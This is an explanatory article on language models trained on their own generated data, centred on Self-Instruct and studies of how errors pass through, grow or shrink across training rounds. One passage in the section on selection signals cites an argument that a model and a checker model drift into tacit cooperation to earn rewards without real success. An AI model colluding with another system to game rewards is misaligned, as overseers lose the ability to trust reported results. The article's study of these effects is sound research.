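# Self-Instruct and the Errors of the Model That Writes Its Own Training Data

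## How a language model comes to train on its own output

Self-training a language model means training it further on text it wrote. In one of the best-known forms, described in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3, an OpenAI model, write tasks and answers, and then trained GPT-3 on them. This saves developers a great deal of human labour, but it also lets the model's mistakes into its training data. What happens to those mistakes depends on how the developer selects the data and how often the process repeats.

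### The stages of training

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, a developer runs a very large body of text through the model, today often trillions of tokens, and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. "Base model" usually means the model this stage produces, but in the study of self-training it is more convenient to use the term for the model before any training on its own output. For the GPT-3 of 2022, both definitions refer to the same model.

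After pretraining, a model continues text, which is different from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009.

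Instruction tuning deals with this by training the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses. The usual technique is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each token in the response the developer supplies. It includes no check on whether the response is true, so it reinforces wrong answers in the data in the same way as right ones.

A language model generates text by sampling, which means it draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and draws again. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw by raising each to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling them to add up to one. Suppose a model has two possible one-token answers, a right one at 70% and a wrong one at 30%. At temperature 1, these probabilities don't change. At 0.5, the wrong answer drops to about 16%, and at 0 the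 model always gives the right answer, because it is more probable. If the wrong answer were more probable, the model would always give that instead. Error rates before and after training are therefore comparable only at the same temperature.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven of ten answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the other three are wrong and get 0, each right answer counts for about +0.65 and each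 wrong one for about −1.53. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If the scorer mistakenly gave 1 to the three wrong answers and 0 to the seven right ones, each wrong answer would count for about +1.53. The reward may come from a comparison with a known solution, from running a program, from a model trained on human judgments, from a language model acting as judge, or from agreement among the model's own samples.

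Preference optimisation starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or a model has marked one response as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these pairs without a separate reward model. For each response, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the model being trained and its probability under a frozen copy from before training. The loss falls as this value rises for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Because the comparison is relative, DPO still favours one response when both are wrong.

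### Why developers use text written by models

Wang and colleagues (2022) turned to model-written instructions because human-written ones are expensive to collect and tend to cover only a small set of popular language-processing tasks. Human data is still expensive. In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert puts a single human preference judgment at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a judgment by a strong model at less than a cent. Public human text may also run out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a projection whose median date for its full use is 2028.

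Synthetic data, meaning training data written by any model, is now common. Lambert judges that synthetic generation has "largely won" for instruction data, because strong models write better responses than most human writers can supply at scale. He finds the picture more mixed for preference data, where academic work gets comparable results from synthetic judgments but the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. Synthetic datasets have also grown. Alpaca, an early instruction set from 2023, has 52,000 prompts and on the order of 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has on the order of 10 billion tokens.

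Pretraining data now also includes text written by models. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large's 20-trillion-token pretraining mix. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, an entirely synthetic pretraining corpus built from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares generators from 135 million to 27 billion parameters and finds that rephrasing source text well does not always require a model with more than 10 billion.

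Less is public about the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists synthetic text, images, audio and video from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialised internal and third-party models, but does not give their share of the training data. Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* also lists synthetic data among the training material. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin found 39 of the EU summaries. Its review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), reports unclear wording about synthetic data, even though the official template has fields for it. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an assessment of Anthropic's summary for another model, notes that Anthropic does not list the models that generated the synthetic data. Outsiders can tell that the leading developers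 use such data, but not how much or, in some cases, which model generated it.

### Self-generated data and distillation

A model's errors can return to it only if it trains on data it wrote. The generator is the model that writes the data. Self-generated data are examples that the generator then trains on. In distillation, a student model learns from examples written by another model, usually a stronger one.

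Most of the large figures above do not measure self-generated data. Trinity Large cannot have written its own pretraining corpus, since it did not yet exist. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so the GPT-5.6 text in its training data comes from a separate, though closely related, model. In distillation, a student model can learn its teacher's errors, but it can also learn things it didn't know. When a model trains on its own output, anything new has to come from the human examples that start the process or from the choice of which outputs to keep.

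Training on self-generated data is common because reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model itself sampled. Some developers also use methods other than rewards. Lambert describes how Cursor, a maker of coding software, trained its model Composer 2.5 partly by self-distillation. The model checks its own coding attempts against a list of common bugs and inserts a hint where it detects one. Training then makes its output without the hint more like its output with the hint. On-policy distillation is a mixed form in which the student model writes the text and a teacher model grades every token.

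In Self-Instruct, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same GPT-3 that had written the data. Alpaca's makers borrowed the procedure but used it to fine-tune one model on data written by another. Papers sometimes confuse the two methods. For example, van Duijn and colleagues present Self-Instruct as a way to tune smaller open models on data from a stronger proprietary one, which is a description of Alpaca.

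### Three things that can happen to an error

If a base model answers a certain question wrongly 30% of the time at temperature 1, about 300 of every 1,000 answers it writes will be wrong. If the developer trains the model on all 1,000, and it learns to reproduce them in the same proportions, it will still be wrong about 30% of the time. This is an example of inheritance, which means that the error is about as frequent after training as it was in the generator. Amplification means that the error becomes more frequent, rising from 30% to, say, 46%. Correction means that it becomes less frequent, falling to, say, 18%.

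Selection alone can produce either of the last two figures. A filter that keeps every right answer and half of the wrong ones leaves 700 right and 150 wrong, an error share of 18%. One that keeps every wrong answer and half of the right ones leaves 350 right and 300 wrong, an error share of 46%. Selection multiplies the ratio of wrong to right answers by the share of wrong answers the filter accepts (its false-positive rate) divided by the share of right answers it accepts. If the newly trained model writes the next batch and the same filter is applied again, the ratio changes by the same factor each time.

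| What the filter keeps | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| All right answers, half of the wrong | 30% | 18% | 10% | 5% |
| Half of the right answers, all wrong | 30% | 46% | 63% | 77% |

The bottom row shows error compounding, which is amplification that continues because each round starts from the worsened result of the last. The filter in the middle row is poor and lets through half of all mistakes, but it still nearly eliminates them over successive rounds because it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

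This arithmetic simplifies real training, in which developers often keep only one answer per question. That answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, and with enough training on it, the model will give it nearly every time. Before training, the model was wrong 30% of the time on each question. Afterwards, it is wrong nearly every time on about three questions in ten and right nearly every time on the rest, so the average error rate is still 30%. Training on one question also changes the answers to others, an effect the table doesn't include. The same reasoning applies to a social bias, with the frequency of the biased answer in place of the error rate.

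The worry that a model will learn from its own errors predates chatbots. In semi-supervised learning, where a network has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, a common method is to treat the network's predictions on the unlabelled examples as correct. These predictions are called pseudo-labels. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) showed that image classifiers trained with the plain version of this method overfit to their own wrong labels, an effect known as confirmation bias. It reduced the effect partly by guaranteeing a minimum number of truly labelled examples in every training batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that the effect gets worse as the number of true labels falls.

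### What selects the data, and what passes between rounds

Two facts about a self-training loop mostly determine which row of the table it resembles. One is the selection signal, which determines which examples stay in the data or earn a reward. The signal can be a filter, a program, a vote among sampled answers, or a judge, and some loops have none. Lambert associates model collapse, the progressive loss of quality and rare content in models that train repeatedly on model output, mainly with unfiltered and repetitive text from a single model.

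Researchers disagree about how independent the signal has to be. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues that cumulative improvement needs a signal from outside the model's own preferences, because a language model works on statistical regularities and has no built-in criterion for telling good data from bad. It also argues that adding a second model as a checker isn't enough, because the two tend to fall into tacit cooperation that earns rewards without real success. Yang and colleagues treat independence as a matter of degree. They argue that the less a reward rests on independent evidence, the more exposed it is to miscalibration, to errors that the model and scorer share, and to exploitation. The arithmetic above favours this milder position, at least for a single round, since an internal signal can help as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Experiments are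 needed to show whether it still does so once the model has trained against it.

Setups also differ in what the developer passes from one round to the next. A round consists of generating data, optionally selecting from them, and training on the result. In carried-over rounds, training continues from the weights that the previous round produced. In reset rounds, training restarts each time from the same initial model, and the developer passes on only the data.

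*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) carries the weights of both a teacher and a student model from each round into the next. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's over many training steps. In each round, the teacher writes new problems, checks them and supplies the targets. The argument for this design is that a better teacher writes better problems, gives more accurate targets and lets fewer wrong examples through, while the averaging keeps only improvements that persist across batches. The averaging does smooth out random errors, but it can't remove a mistake that the teacher makes in every batch, because that mistake persists too.

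Restarting from the initial model each round prevents one kind of damage from building up. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that at each fine-tuning step new synthetic data can overwrite weights that the model needs for what it learned earlier. A restart undoes that damage, but the restarted model still trains on any errors in the last batch of data. After heavy training, it takes on the proportions of the newest data and the table applies unchanged, but after light training it stays closer to its original 30%. An experiment that resets the model each round may therefore show a milder decline than one that carries the model over under the same filter.

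## GPT-3 trained on instructions it wrote itself

Given only a description of a task, the GPT-3 of 2022 usually produced irrelevant or repetitive text and didn't stop where it should. To change this, Wang and colleagues trained the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, on data it wrote itself, in a single round and with only simple rules to filter the data. They also checked a sample of the data by hand, which gives a rough estimate of how many errors the training data contained.

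### From 175 tasks to 82,439 examples

The researchers and their labmates began by writing 175 tasks. Each had an instruction, such as sorting a list in ascending order, and one instance, meaning an input (a list) and its output (the sorted list). Some instructions, such as a question about exercises for losing belly fat, need no input.

To get new instructions, Wang and colleagues drew eight from the pool of tasks, numbered them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and had GPT-3 continue the list from number nine. Six of the eight came from the human-written tasks, and the other two were instructions GPT-3 had written earlier, included for variety. Errors could first enter at this step, because GPT-3 sometimes wrote an instruction that describes no real task. Their list of flawed instructions includes "The house on fire! go!" Once in the pool, a bad instruction could also be used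 as an example in later prompts.

GPT-3 then followed 31 examples labelled by the researchers to sort the instructions into classification tasks, which have a small set of possible answers, and everything else. A mistake here sent the task to the wrong procedure in the next step but didn't itself put anything false into the data.

GPT-3 then wrote the instances. For most tasks, the prompt contained several worked examples followed by the new instruction, and GPT-3 wrote an input and then an output. Wang and colleagues ran this step at temperature 0, so GPT-3 chose the most probable token each time, after a penalty on tokens it had already used. The wrong answers in the data are therefore mostly ones that GPT-3 rated as more probable than the right ones, at least with that prompt, rather than accidents of random sampling.

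Some of the errors are easy to spot. For an instruction to find the interview candidate with the highest salary, GPT-3 invented six people with meaningless lists of numbers and gave the output "Highest salary". Other errors are in answers that read well. When asked how to buy a car with bitcoins anonymously, GPT-3 had the seller sign the buyer's payment with the seller's own key. This can't work because only the buyer's key can release the buyer's coins. The human-written examples had errors too. One of them, in the fixed prompt for this step, extracts country names from a paragraph but includes "English", "British", "German" and "Chinese" in its answer.

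The last step was filtering, which added a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and scales it by the lengths of the texts. "List three causes of the First World War" and "List three causes of the Second World War" share seven of their eight words in order, which gives a score of 0.875, so the filter would reject whichever came second, even though both are good tasks. It would accept the house on fire example, which resembles nothing else in the pool.

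Other rules removed instructions that were too long or too short, or that contained words such as "image" or "graph", since GPT-3 could only handle text. They also removed duplicate instances, outputs that repeated the input, and instances with the same input but different outputs. This last rule comes closest to checking correctness, because two conflicting answers usually can't both be right. But wrong answers that GPT-3 gave only once, or gave every time, still passed. The rules did little to favour right answers over well-formed wrong ones, so the filtering probably left the share of errors about the same.

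This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances, which cost about $600 to generate. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the data through OpenAI's service for another $338, making two passes over the examples. They varied the layout, for example by putting "Task:" before only some of the instructions, so that the model would not depend on one format. GPT-3 was trained to predict only the outputs, not the instructions or inputs, so a nonsensical instruction could do harm only through the output that followed it. The fine-tuning file that Wang and colleagues released also contains the 175 human-written tasks, about 0.2% as many as the generated instances.

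### Correct examples with one-sided labels

When GPT-3 wrote the input for a classification task before the answer, most of its inputs tended to have the same answer, which would skew the data even if every answer were correct. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences, presumably because most of the sentences in its training data are grammatical.

Suppose GPT-3 writes 100 sentences for this task, 95 of them grammatical, and labels them all correctly. A model that always answers "grammatical" would match 95 of the 100 labels. Training on these examples could teach a model to always give that answer, and checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem because each label is correct.

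Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the order for classification tasks. GPT-3 first wrote the possible labels and then an input to match each one, so a grammar task would get an ungrammatical sentence as well as a grammatical one. This evens out the labels but introduces a new kind of error, because the example is wrong if GPT-3 writes a grammatical sentence for the label "ungrammatical". Wang and colleagues did not measure how often that happened. The fix applied only to the 11,584 instructions that GPT-3 had identified as classification tasks.

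It also doesn't change the model's associations. A human-written example in the prompt pairs the label "Democrats" with an opinion favouring health care for everyone, and "Republicans" with one against high taxes. When GPT-3 filled in its own labels this way, each label appeared equally often, but what it wrote under each one still depended on what it associated with that label.

### How much of the data was wrong

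To judge the quality of the data, Wang and colleagues drew 200 instructions at random, with one instance of each, and one author labeled them. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, and the input suited it in 79%. The output was correct and acceptable in only 58%, and all three parts were valid in 54%. GPT-3 therefore made far more errors in doing the tasks than in inventing them.

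With 200 examples, the 95% margin of error on the 54% figure is about seven percentage points, so the true share of fully valid examples probably lies between 47% and 61%. If 46% of all 82,439 instances had a flaw, about 38,000 were flawed, with a plausible range of 32,000 to 44,000. This estimate assumes that the sampled instances are typical. It would be off if instructions with several instances were better or worse than average, because the sample counted each instruction only once.

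The margin also doesn't account for the labeller's judgment, and no second person labelled the examples for comparison. The standard may have been generous. In one example that Wang and colleagues present as valid, the instructions for tying shoelaces are to wrap the lace around the shoe several times and tuck in the loose end. In notes published with the data, the researchers warn that 46% of the examples may have problems and encourage users to find better filters.

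### What the training changed

The first test used 100 instances of each of 119 language-processing tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of human-written tasks. The models saw only the definition of the task. ROUGE-L scored each answer from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a reference answer. GPT-3 scored 6.8 before training and 39.9 afterwards. InstructGPT-001, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

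A good part of GPT-3's 33-point gain probably came from learning to give an answer and then stop, because the score falls sharply when an answer contains extra words. If the right answer is "Paris" and a model writes "Paris" followed by 19 irrelevant words, it gets about 10 out of 100. T5-LM, which has a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters and also had no instruction tuning, scored 25.7, much higher than GPT-3 did before the training. GPT-3 is unlikely to have been that much less capable than T5-LM.

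Human judgments are more informative. The researchers wrote 252 new instructions of the kind that users might give, covering things like emails, social media and programming. Two of them then rated every response without knowing which model had written it. Wang and colleagues report one rater's results:

| Model | A: satisfying | B: minor errors | C: relevant, significant errors | D: irrelevant or invalid |
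|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0 | 1 | 64 | 187 |
| GPT-3 trained on Super-NaturalInstructions | 74 | 30 | 80 | 68 |
| GPT-3 trained on its own data | 112 | 49 | 66 | 25 |
| GPT-3 trained on both | 83 | 54 | 84 | 31 |
| InstructGPT-001 | 128 | 45 | 61 | 18 |

The raters agreed fairly well on whether a response was acceptable (A or B) but only moderately on the exact grade. GPT-3 trained on its own data had 161 acceptable responses and InstructGPT-001 had 173, a gap of about five percentage points. GPT-3 trained on its own data did better than GPT-3 trained on a similar number of examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, which has far more reliable answers but tasks less like those in this evaluation.

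Adding the Super-NaturalInstructions data to the self-generated data raised the ROUGE-L score from 39.9 to 51.6 but cut the number of satisfying responses from 112 to 83. The higher score seems to reflect familiarity with that benchmark's style, which is also how Self-Instruct explains the high scores of models trained on the benchmark.

Most of the improvement in the ratings came from a drop in Ds, given for irrelevant or invalid responses, from 187 to 25. The number of Cs, given for relevant responses with significant errors, barely changed, from 64 to 66. The errors behind the Cs were not the same before and after training, since the untrained GPT-3 could get a C for a good answer followed by rambling. After training, more than a third of the responses still got a C or a D.

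Beyond about 16,000 instructions, improving the generated answers helped GPT-3 more than adding data. When Wang and colleagues trained it on the 175 human-written tasks alone, 31.0% of its responses got an A. Training on all the generated data, flaws included, raised this to 44.4%, with nearly all of the increase coming by 16,000 instructions. The largest reduced dataset they tried gave 43.7%, a difference of two responses out of 252. When a stronger model rewrote the outputs in the training data, the share of A ratings rose to 54.4%.

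### Why flawed data still helped

Wang and colleagues explain the success by noting that most of the flawed examples are still in the correct format or partly correct. They also conjecture that a large model has already learned a lot about instructions from pretraining, so instruction tuning adjusts it only slightly.

The figures in Self-Instruct support this. When GPT-3 wrote the training data, it was given worked examples first, and 58% of its outputs were correct. When it was given the 252 new instructions without examples, it produced no satisfying responses. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but GPT-3 clearly had abilities that it did not show without examples. Training on its own outputs made it use those abilities when given only an instruction.

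Later experiments separate the form of an answer from its content. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) trained some models on task descriptions cut down to little more than the possible outputs, and others on instructions with deliberately wrong examples. With up to 50 training instances per task, models trained with wrong examples did almost as well as those trained with the original ones. At 200 instances, correct examples gave a slight advantage. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), base models learned to follow instructions in general after training on responses without instructions, and even after training on a single narrow task such as writing poems.

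*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru et al., 2024) compared models' token probabilities before and after instruction tuning. With LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights, the differences were concentrated in the first 5% of each sentence. After that, the tuned model mostly produced what the base model would have produced. A factual error later in a training example does little damage to a model that learns mainly how to start a response.

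*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) estimates how much a pretrained model has to learn to reach a given score. It looks for the shortest program that brings the model to that score, counting any training data or changed weights as part of the program. For instruction following, a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, was enough to reach the best score obtained, whereas pretraining had used terabytes. The figure is an upper bound, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. Critics object that a model often keeps improving well after the first few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this, so their definition always names a target score. Self-Instruct shows the same pattern, with a large improvement from 175 tasks and a smaller one from the next 16,000 instructions.

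Training on short answers can also harm a model. *InstructReplay* (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs with answers of about 30 tokens, and their responses to other requests became short too. On a set of reasoning problems, the share of answers that the scoring program could not read rose from 6% to 45%. The damage was much smaller on tests that measured knowledge through the probabilities of given answers. GPT-3's outputs in the Self-Instruct data averaged only 19 words, so training on them probably pushed it towards brief answers as well.

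Partly correct content is harder to test because the experiment must vary how wrong an answer is while keeping its style the same. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Shape of Thought* with step-by-step solutions to competition mathematics problems. Gemma-2-27B wrote the solutions, and they trained a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family on them. Before this training, the smaller model solved 12% of the test problems when given no examples.

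| Solutions used for training | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 17% |
| Model-written, right final answer | 23% |
| Model-written, wrong final answer | 19% |
| Right final answers, with 25% thoroughly flawed solutions mixed in | 18% |
| 50% thoroughly flawed | 14% |
| 75% thoroughly flawed | 12% |
| All thoroughly flawed | 8% |

With 500 test problems, differences of a point or two mean little, but the fall from 23% to 8% is too large to be chance. The model that scored 8% did worse than before it was trained. All the figures are somewhat flattering, because each is the best score the model reached at any point in training. Solutions with wrong final answers did far less harm than thoroughly flawed ones. When Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions with wrong final answers, six had only minor problems, such as a slip in arithmetic. Of ten solutions with right final answers,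 four were fundamentally flawed. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that what a model learns from a wrong answer depends on how much of it is right.

Other studies of reasoning found a similar tolerance for errors in training data. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that training on incorrect samples had little effect as long as the long chains of reasoning kept their structure. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), Llama3-8B got better at puzzles about who is lying even when every answer it trained on was wrong, though a wrong answer to such a puzzle can still be right about most of the people in it.

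Errors do more harm, though, when an answer has to be exactly right. In the number game Countdown, players combine given numbers to hit a target, and a near miss doesn't count. Chandra and colleagues' small Gemma model solved 36% of the puzzles after training on correct solutions, but 16% after training on incorrect ones. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate the part of alignment training that only changes the surface of a model's responses. That part accounted for much of the effect on safety and toxicity but fell clearly short of the full effect in mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues think this study defines "superficial" too narrowly, because it allows changes only to the model's last layer, but their objection doesn't affect the Countdown result.

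Wang and colleagues' explanation leaves out the possibility that a model learns more easily from text in its own style. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B solved 92.5% of a set of school mathematics problems before fine-tuning, 83.09% after training on the correct, human-written solutions, and 94.62% after training on solutions it had written itself. In Chandra and colleagues' experiment, having the larger model rephrase the human solutions raised the small model's score from 17% to 20% without making the solutions any more correct. The advantage of a model's own style may therefore offset some of the errors in its data. In the 2022 study, style and the choice of tasks changed together, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

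But when Ghosh and colleagues trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, its answers moved much further from those of the base model and became less accurate. The wrong tokens in its answers had very probably come from training examples on similar subjects. OpenAI had not disclosed which weights its fine-tuning service changed, so nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-3's training was closer to LoRA or to full training. One of GPT-3's responses does look borrowed from its training data. Told to write a ticket for Jira, a program for tracking work, about a new employee's arrival, it wrote an email that began "Hi [Manager]". An email in its training data begins "Hi [Friend]" and then describes trouble at work.

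### What the study leaves open

Wang and colleagues name three limitations. First, language models do best on the kinds of text that are common in their pretraining data, so the authors expect the method to help most with common kinds of task and to be fragile with unusual ones. Second, they suspect that the method depends on large models, since a small one may have too little to draw on when it generates its own training data. They note that instruction tuning with human data also helps large models more. Finally, they worry that the process could amplify social biases such as stereotypes and slurs, and they cite the one-sided labels as a sign of biases GPT-3 already had.

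The study doesn't test any of these three expectations, though all are reasonable. It used one size of GPT-3, did not score common and rare tasks separately, and did not measure bias before and after training.

The Self-Instruct paper calls its algorithm iterative, but only the pool of tasks grew from step to step. GPT-3's weights stayed the same throughout generation, and the fine-tuned model never wrote any training data. Errors also had little chance to build up within the pool, because only instructions went back into the prompts, and six of the eight in each prompt were human-written. The outputs, which contained most of the errors, never went back, because the prompts for writing instances always used the same human-written examples. A wrong answer early in generation therefore could not lead to another one later. To find out whether errors compound, the researchers would have had to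 let the fine-tuned model write a second dataset and train on that.

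## What changes when a weaker or a stronger model writes the data

Wang and colleagues also tested how much GPT-3's poor answers had hurt the model trained on them. They kept every generated instruction and input but replaced the outputs with new ones from InstructGPT-003, the best general-purpose model available to them, and trained GPT-3 on the result. The number of satisfying responses rose from 112 to about 137 out of 252, more than InstructGPT-001's 128. With only 252 instructions, the margin of error on this gain of ten percentage points is about nine points either way.

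Because the tasks stayed the same, the gain must have come from the outputs. These were probably clearer and fuller as well as more accurate, because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT-003 partly on human preferences. Wang and colleagues didn't check the new outputs by hand, so nobody knows how far the share of correct ones rose above GPT-3's 58%. The unsuitable inputs, about a fifth of the total, stayed in the data, so the test doesn't show how much more GPT-3 would have gained if the stronger model had written the tasks too.

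### Errors in data from a stronger model

In 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training Meta's LLaMA on examples written entirely by a stronger model, InstructGPT-003. This is distillation, so any mistakes in the data came from InstructGPT-003 rather than LLaMA.

Volunteers later corrected or removed many of Alpaca's entries. In *DONKII*, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2024) drew 300 of these entries and paired each with the most similar entry in the cleaned dataset. Three of the researchers judged, without knowing which was which, whether one of the two was clearly worse because of an error. They counted an error only if all three agreed, and found 146.

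| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 77 | The words "No input required" in the input field |
| Task that needs images, tables or web access | 29 | Summarising a newspaper article from its web address |
| Wrong fact or arithmetic | 14 | The mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 given as 6.4 (it is 6.8) |
| Other incorrect output | 13 | An answer for 2, 4 and 8 when the numbers were 2, 4 and 2008 |
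| Missing information or unclear instruction | 13 | A request for a tweet about an article that isn't there |

These figures don't give an error rate for Alpaca, because the volunteers had already singled out every Alpaca entry in the sample. They also worked partly with automatic rules, which find stray placeholder text more easily than factual errors. The small number of wrong answers in the table is therefore weak evidence that InstructGPT-003 made fewer of them than GPT-3.

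Some of the flawed tasks led InstructGPT-003 to make things up. When told to write a tweet about an article that was missing from the task, it wrote that an animal rescue in Thailand had freed 63 bears. Weber-Genzel and colleagues argue that a model should ask for the missing information, and an example like this one trains it to invent that information instead.

Researchers tested whether errors pass into a trained model using Super-NaturalInstructions instead of Alpaca, because they could compare its tasks before and after peer review. They trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on 117 tasks. One copy's data had errors in 17 of the tasks, which made about 8% of the 6,985 examples wrong, while the other copy's data had corrected versions of those tasks. The two scored almost the same on new tasks, 35.7 and 35.9 on ROUGE-L. The copy trained on the errors even gave the right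 answer to examples that had wrong answers in its training data.

T0 did learn an error from its data. One prompt in its training set was for judging whether two questions had the same meaning, but the output was always blank by mistake. Whenever Weber-Genzel and colleagues gave T0 that prompt, it returned nothing. T0 probably learned the error because it was consistent. Its training data had no correct answer to that prompt, whereas the T5 model's data had many correct examples of other tasks. GPT-3's data had an error rate far above 8%, and GPT-3 wrote its outputs at temperature 0, which makes it likely to repeat the same mistake on similar questions. The T5 result is therefore only limited reassurance about self-generated data.

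Errors like Alpaca's are also hard to find automatically. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked examples by how low a probability a model assigned to their outputs during training. The best version of this method reached an average precision of 84% on errors they had planted in another dataset, compared with 50% for a random ranking. On the Alpaca errors it reached 55%, compared with 45% for a random ranking.

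### Smaller models as generators

Wang and colleagues suspected that their method would work best with large models. Lee, Sultan and colleagues (2023), in *Ensemble-Instruct*, tried it with smaller, openly available ones. They trained the same 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on each dataset and measured its ROUGE-L score on the Super-NaturalInstructions test tasks, so differences in score reflect the data rather than the model being trained.

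| Generator | Procedure | Examples | Pythia's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No training | 0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | Self-Instruct | 82,612 | 34.4 |
| Falcon (40 billion) | Self-Instruct | 38,624 | 25.6 |
| UL2 and GPT-NeoXT-Chat (20 billion each) | Self-Instruct | 24,984 | 28.5 |
| Falcon | Simpler prompts | 30,537 | 34.4 |
| UL2 and GPT-NeoXT-Chat | Simpler prompts | 25,660 | 33.6 |

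With the original prompts, the smaller generators produced clearly worse data. Lee and colleagues then wrote separate prompts for tasks that need an input and tasks that don't, each with examples of only that kind. This nearly closed the gap, even though the new datasets were less than half the size of GPT-3's. Much of the shortfall therefore came from prompts the smaller models couldn't follow, and less of it from gaps in their knowledge.

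The small generators also skewed the data towards easy tasks. Under the original procedure, 84% of the examples from UL2 and GPT-NeoXT-Chat had no input, compared with 44% of GPT-3's. Such examples are easier to write than ones that need both an input and a matching output. For 100 instructions that needed both, Falcon wrote 72 valid instances and GPT-NeoXT-Chat wrote 40. FLAN-UL2, an instruction-tuned version of UL2, wrote none, even though it was by far the best of the generators at doing the test tasks, with a score of 77.5.

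Lee and colleagues had instruction-tuned models answer the tasks that other models had invented. A program compared three answers to each task, kept one of the two most similar, and discarded the example if any two had almost nothing in common. The data from UL2 and GPT-NeoXT-Chat raised Pythia's score to 38.3 when two FLAN models supplied the extra answers. But the FLAN models had trained on Super-NaturalInstructions data, so some of this gain probably came from familiarity with the benchmark. When models without instruction tuning supplied the extra answers to Falcon's tasks, Pythia's score fell from 34.4 to 32.9.

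One of the researchers checked 140 of the examples this process produced and rated 77% of those without an input as good, but only 55% of those with one. The full dataset has about equal numbers of each kind, which suggests that about 66% of it is good. Wang and colleagues found 54% of GPT-3's data fully valid, but a different person decided what counted as valid.

### Small models trained on their own data

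In *SELF-GUIDE*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on data it had written itself, whereas Pythia learned from other models' data. They gave Vicuna-7B, which had already been through instruction tuning, an instruction and three examples of a single task. Vicuna wrote more inputs and answered them. They then used simple rules to remove outputs that were noisy or of unusual length, and trained Vicuna on the rest. Its average accuracy on seven classification tasks rose from 33.2% to 47.7%, and its average ROUGE-L score on four writing tasks rose from 41.6 to 59.4.

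Most of the gain in classification depended little on whether the labels were correct. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the labels in the self-generated data with random ones, Vicuna still reached 42.0%. Before training, 45% of its responses contained no usable label, and afterwards every response had one.

Training also did some harm that the average doesn't show. On two of the tasks, Vicuna scored about 33% after training, and the label frequencies Zhao and colleagues report are consistent with it giving the same one of three labels nearly every time. That score counts as a gain of 33 points on one task, because Vicuna had hardly ever given a label before training, but it is a loss of 18 points on the other.

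On a third task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, Vicuna initially got 90% right. Another 7% of its responses had no label, so only about 3% had the wrong one. A single round of training on its own data amplified these errors, raising the share of wrong labels to 18%. The label frequencies imply that nearly all of these mistakes went in the same direction. Vicuna could already do this task well, so learning the format could help only a little, and the errors in its own labels could do more harm.

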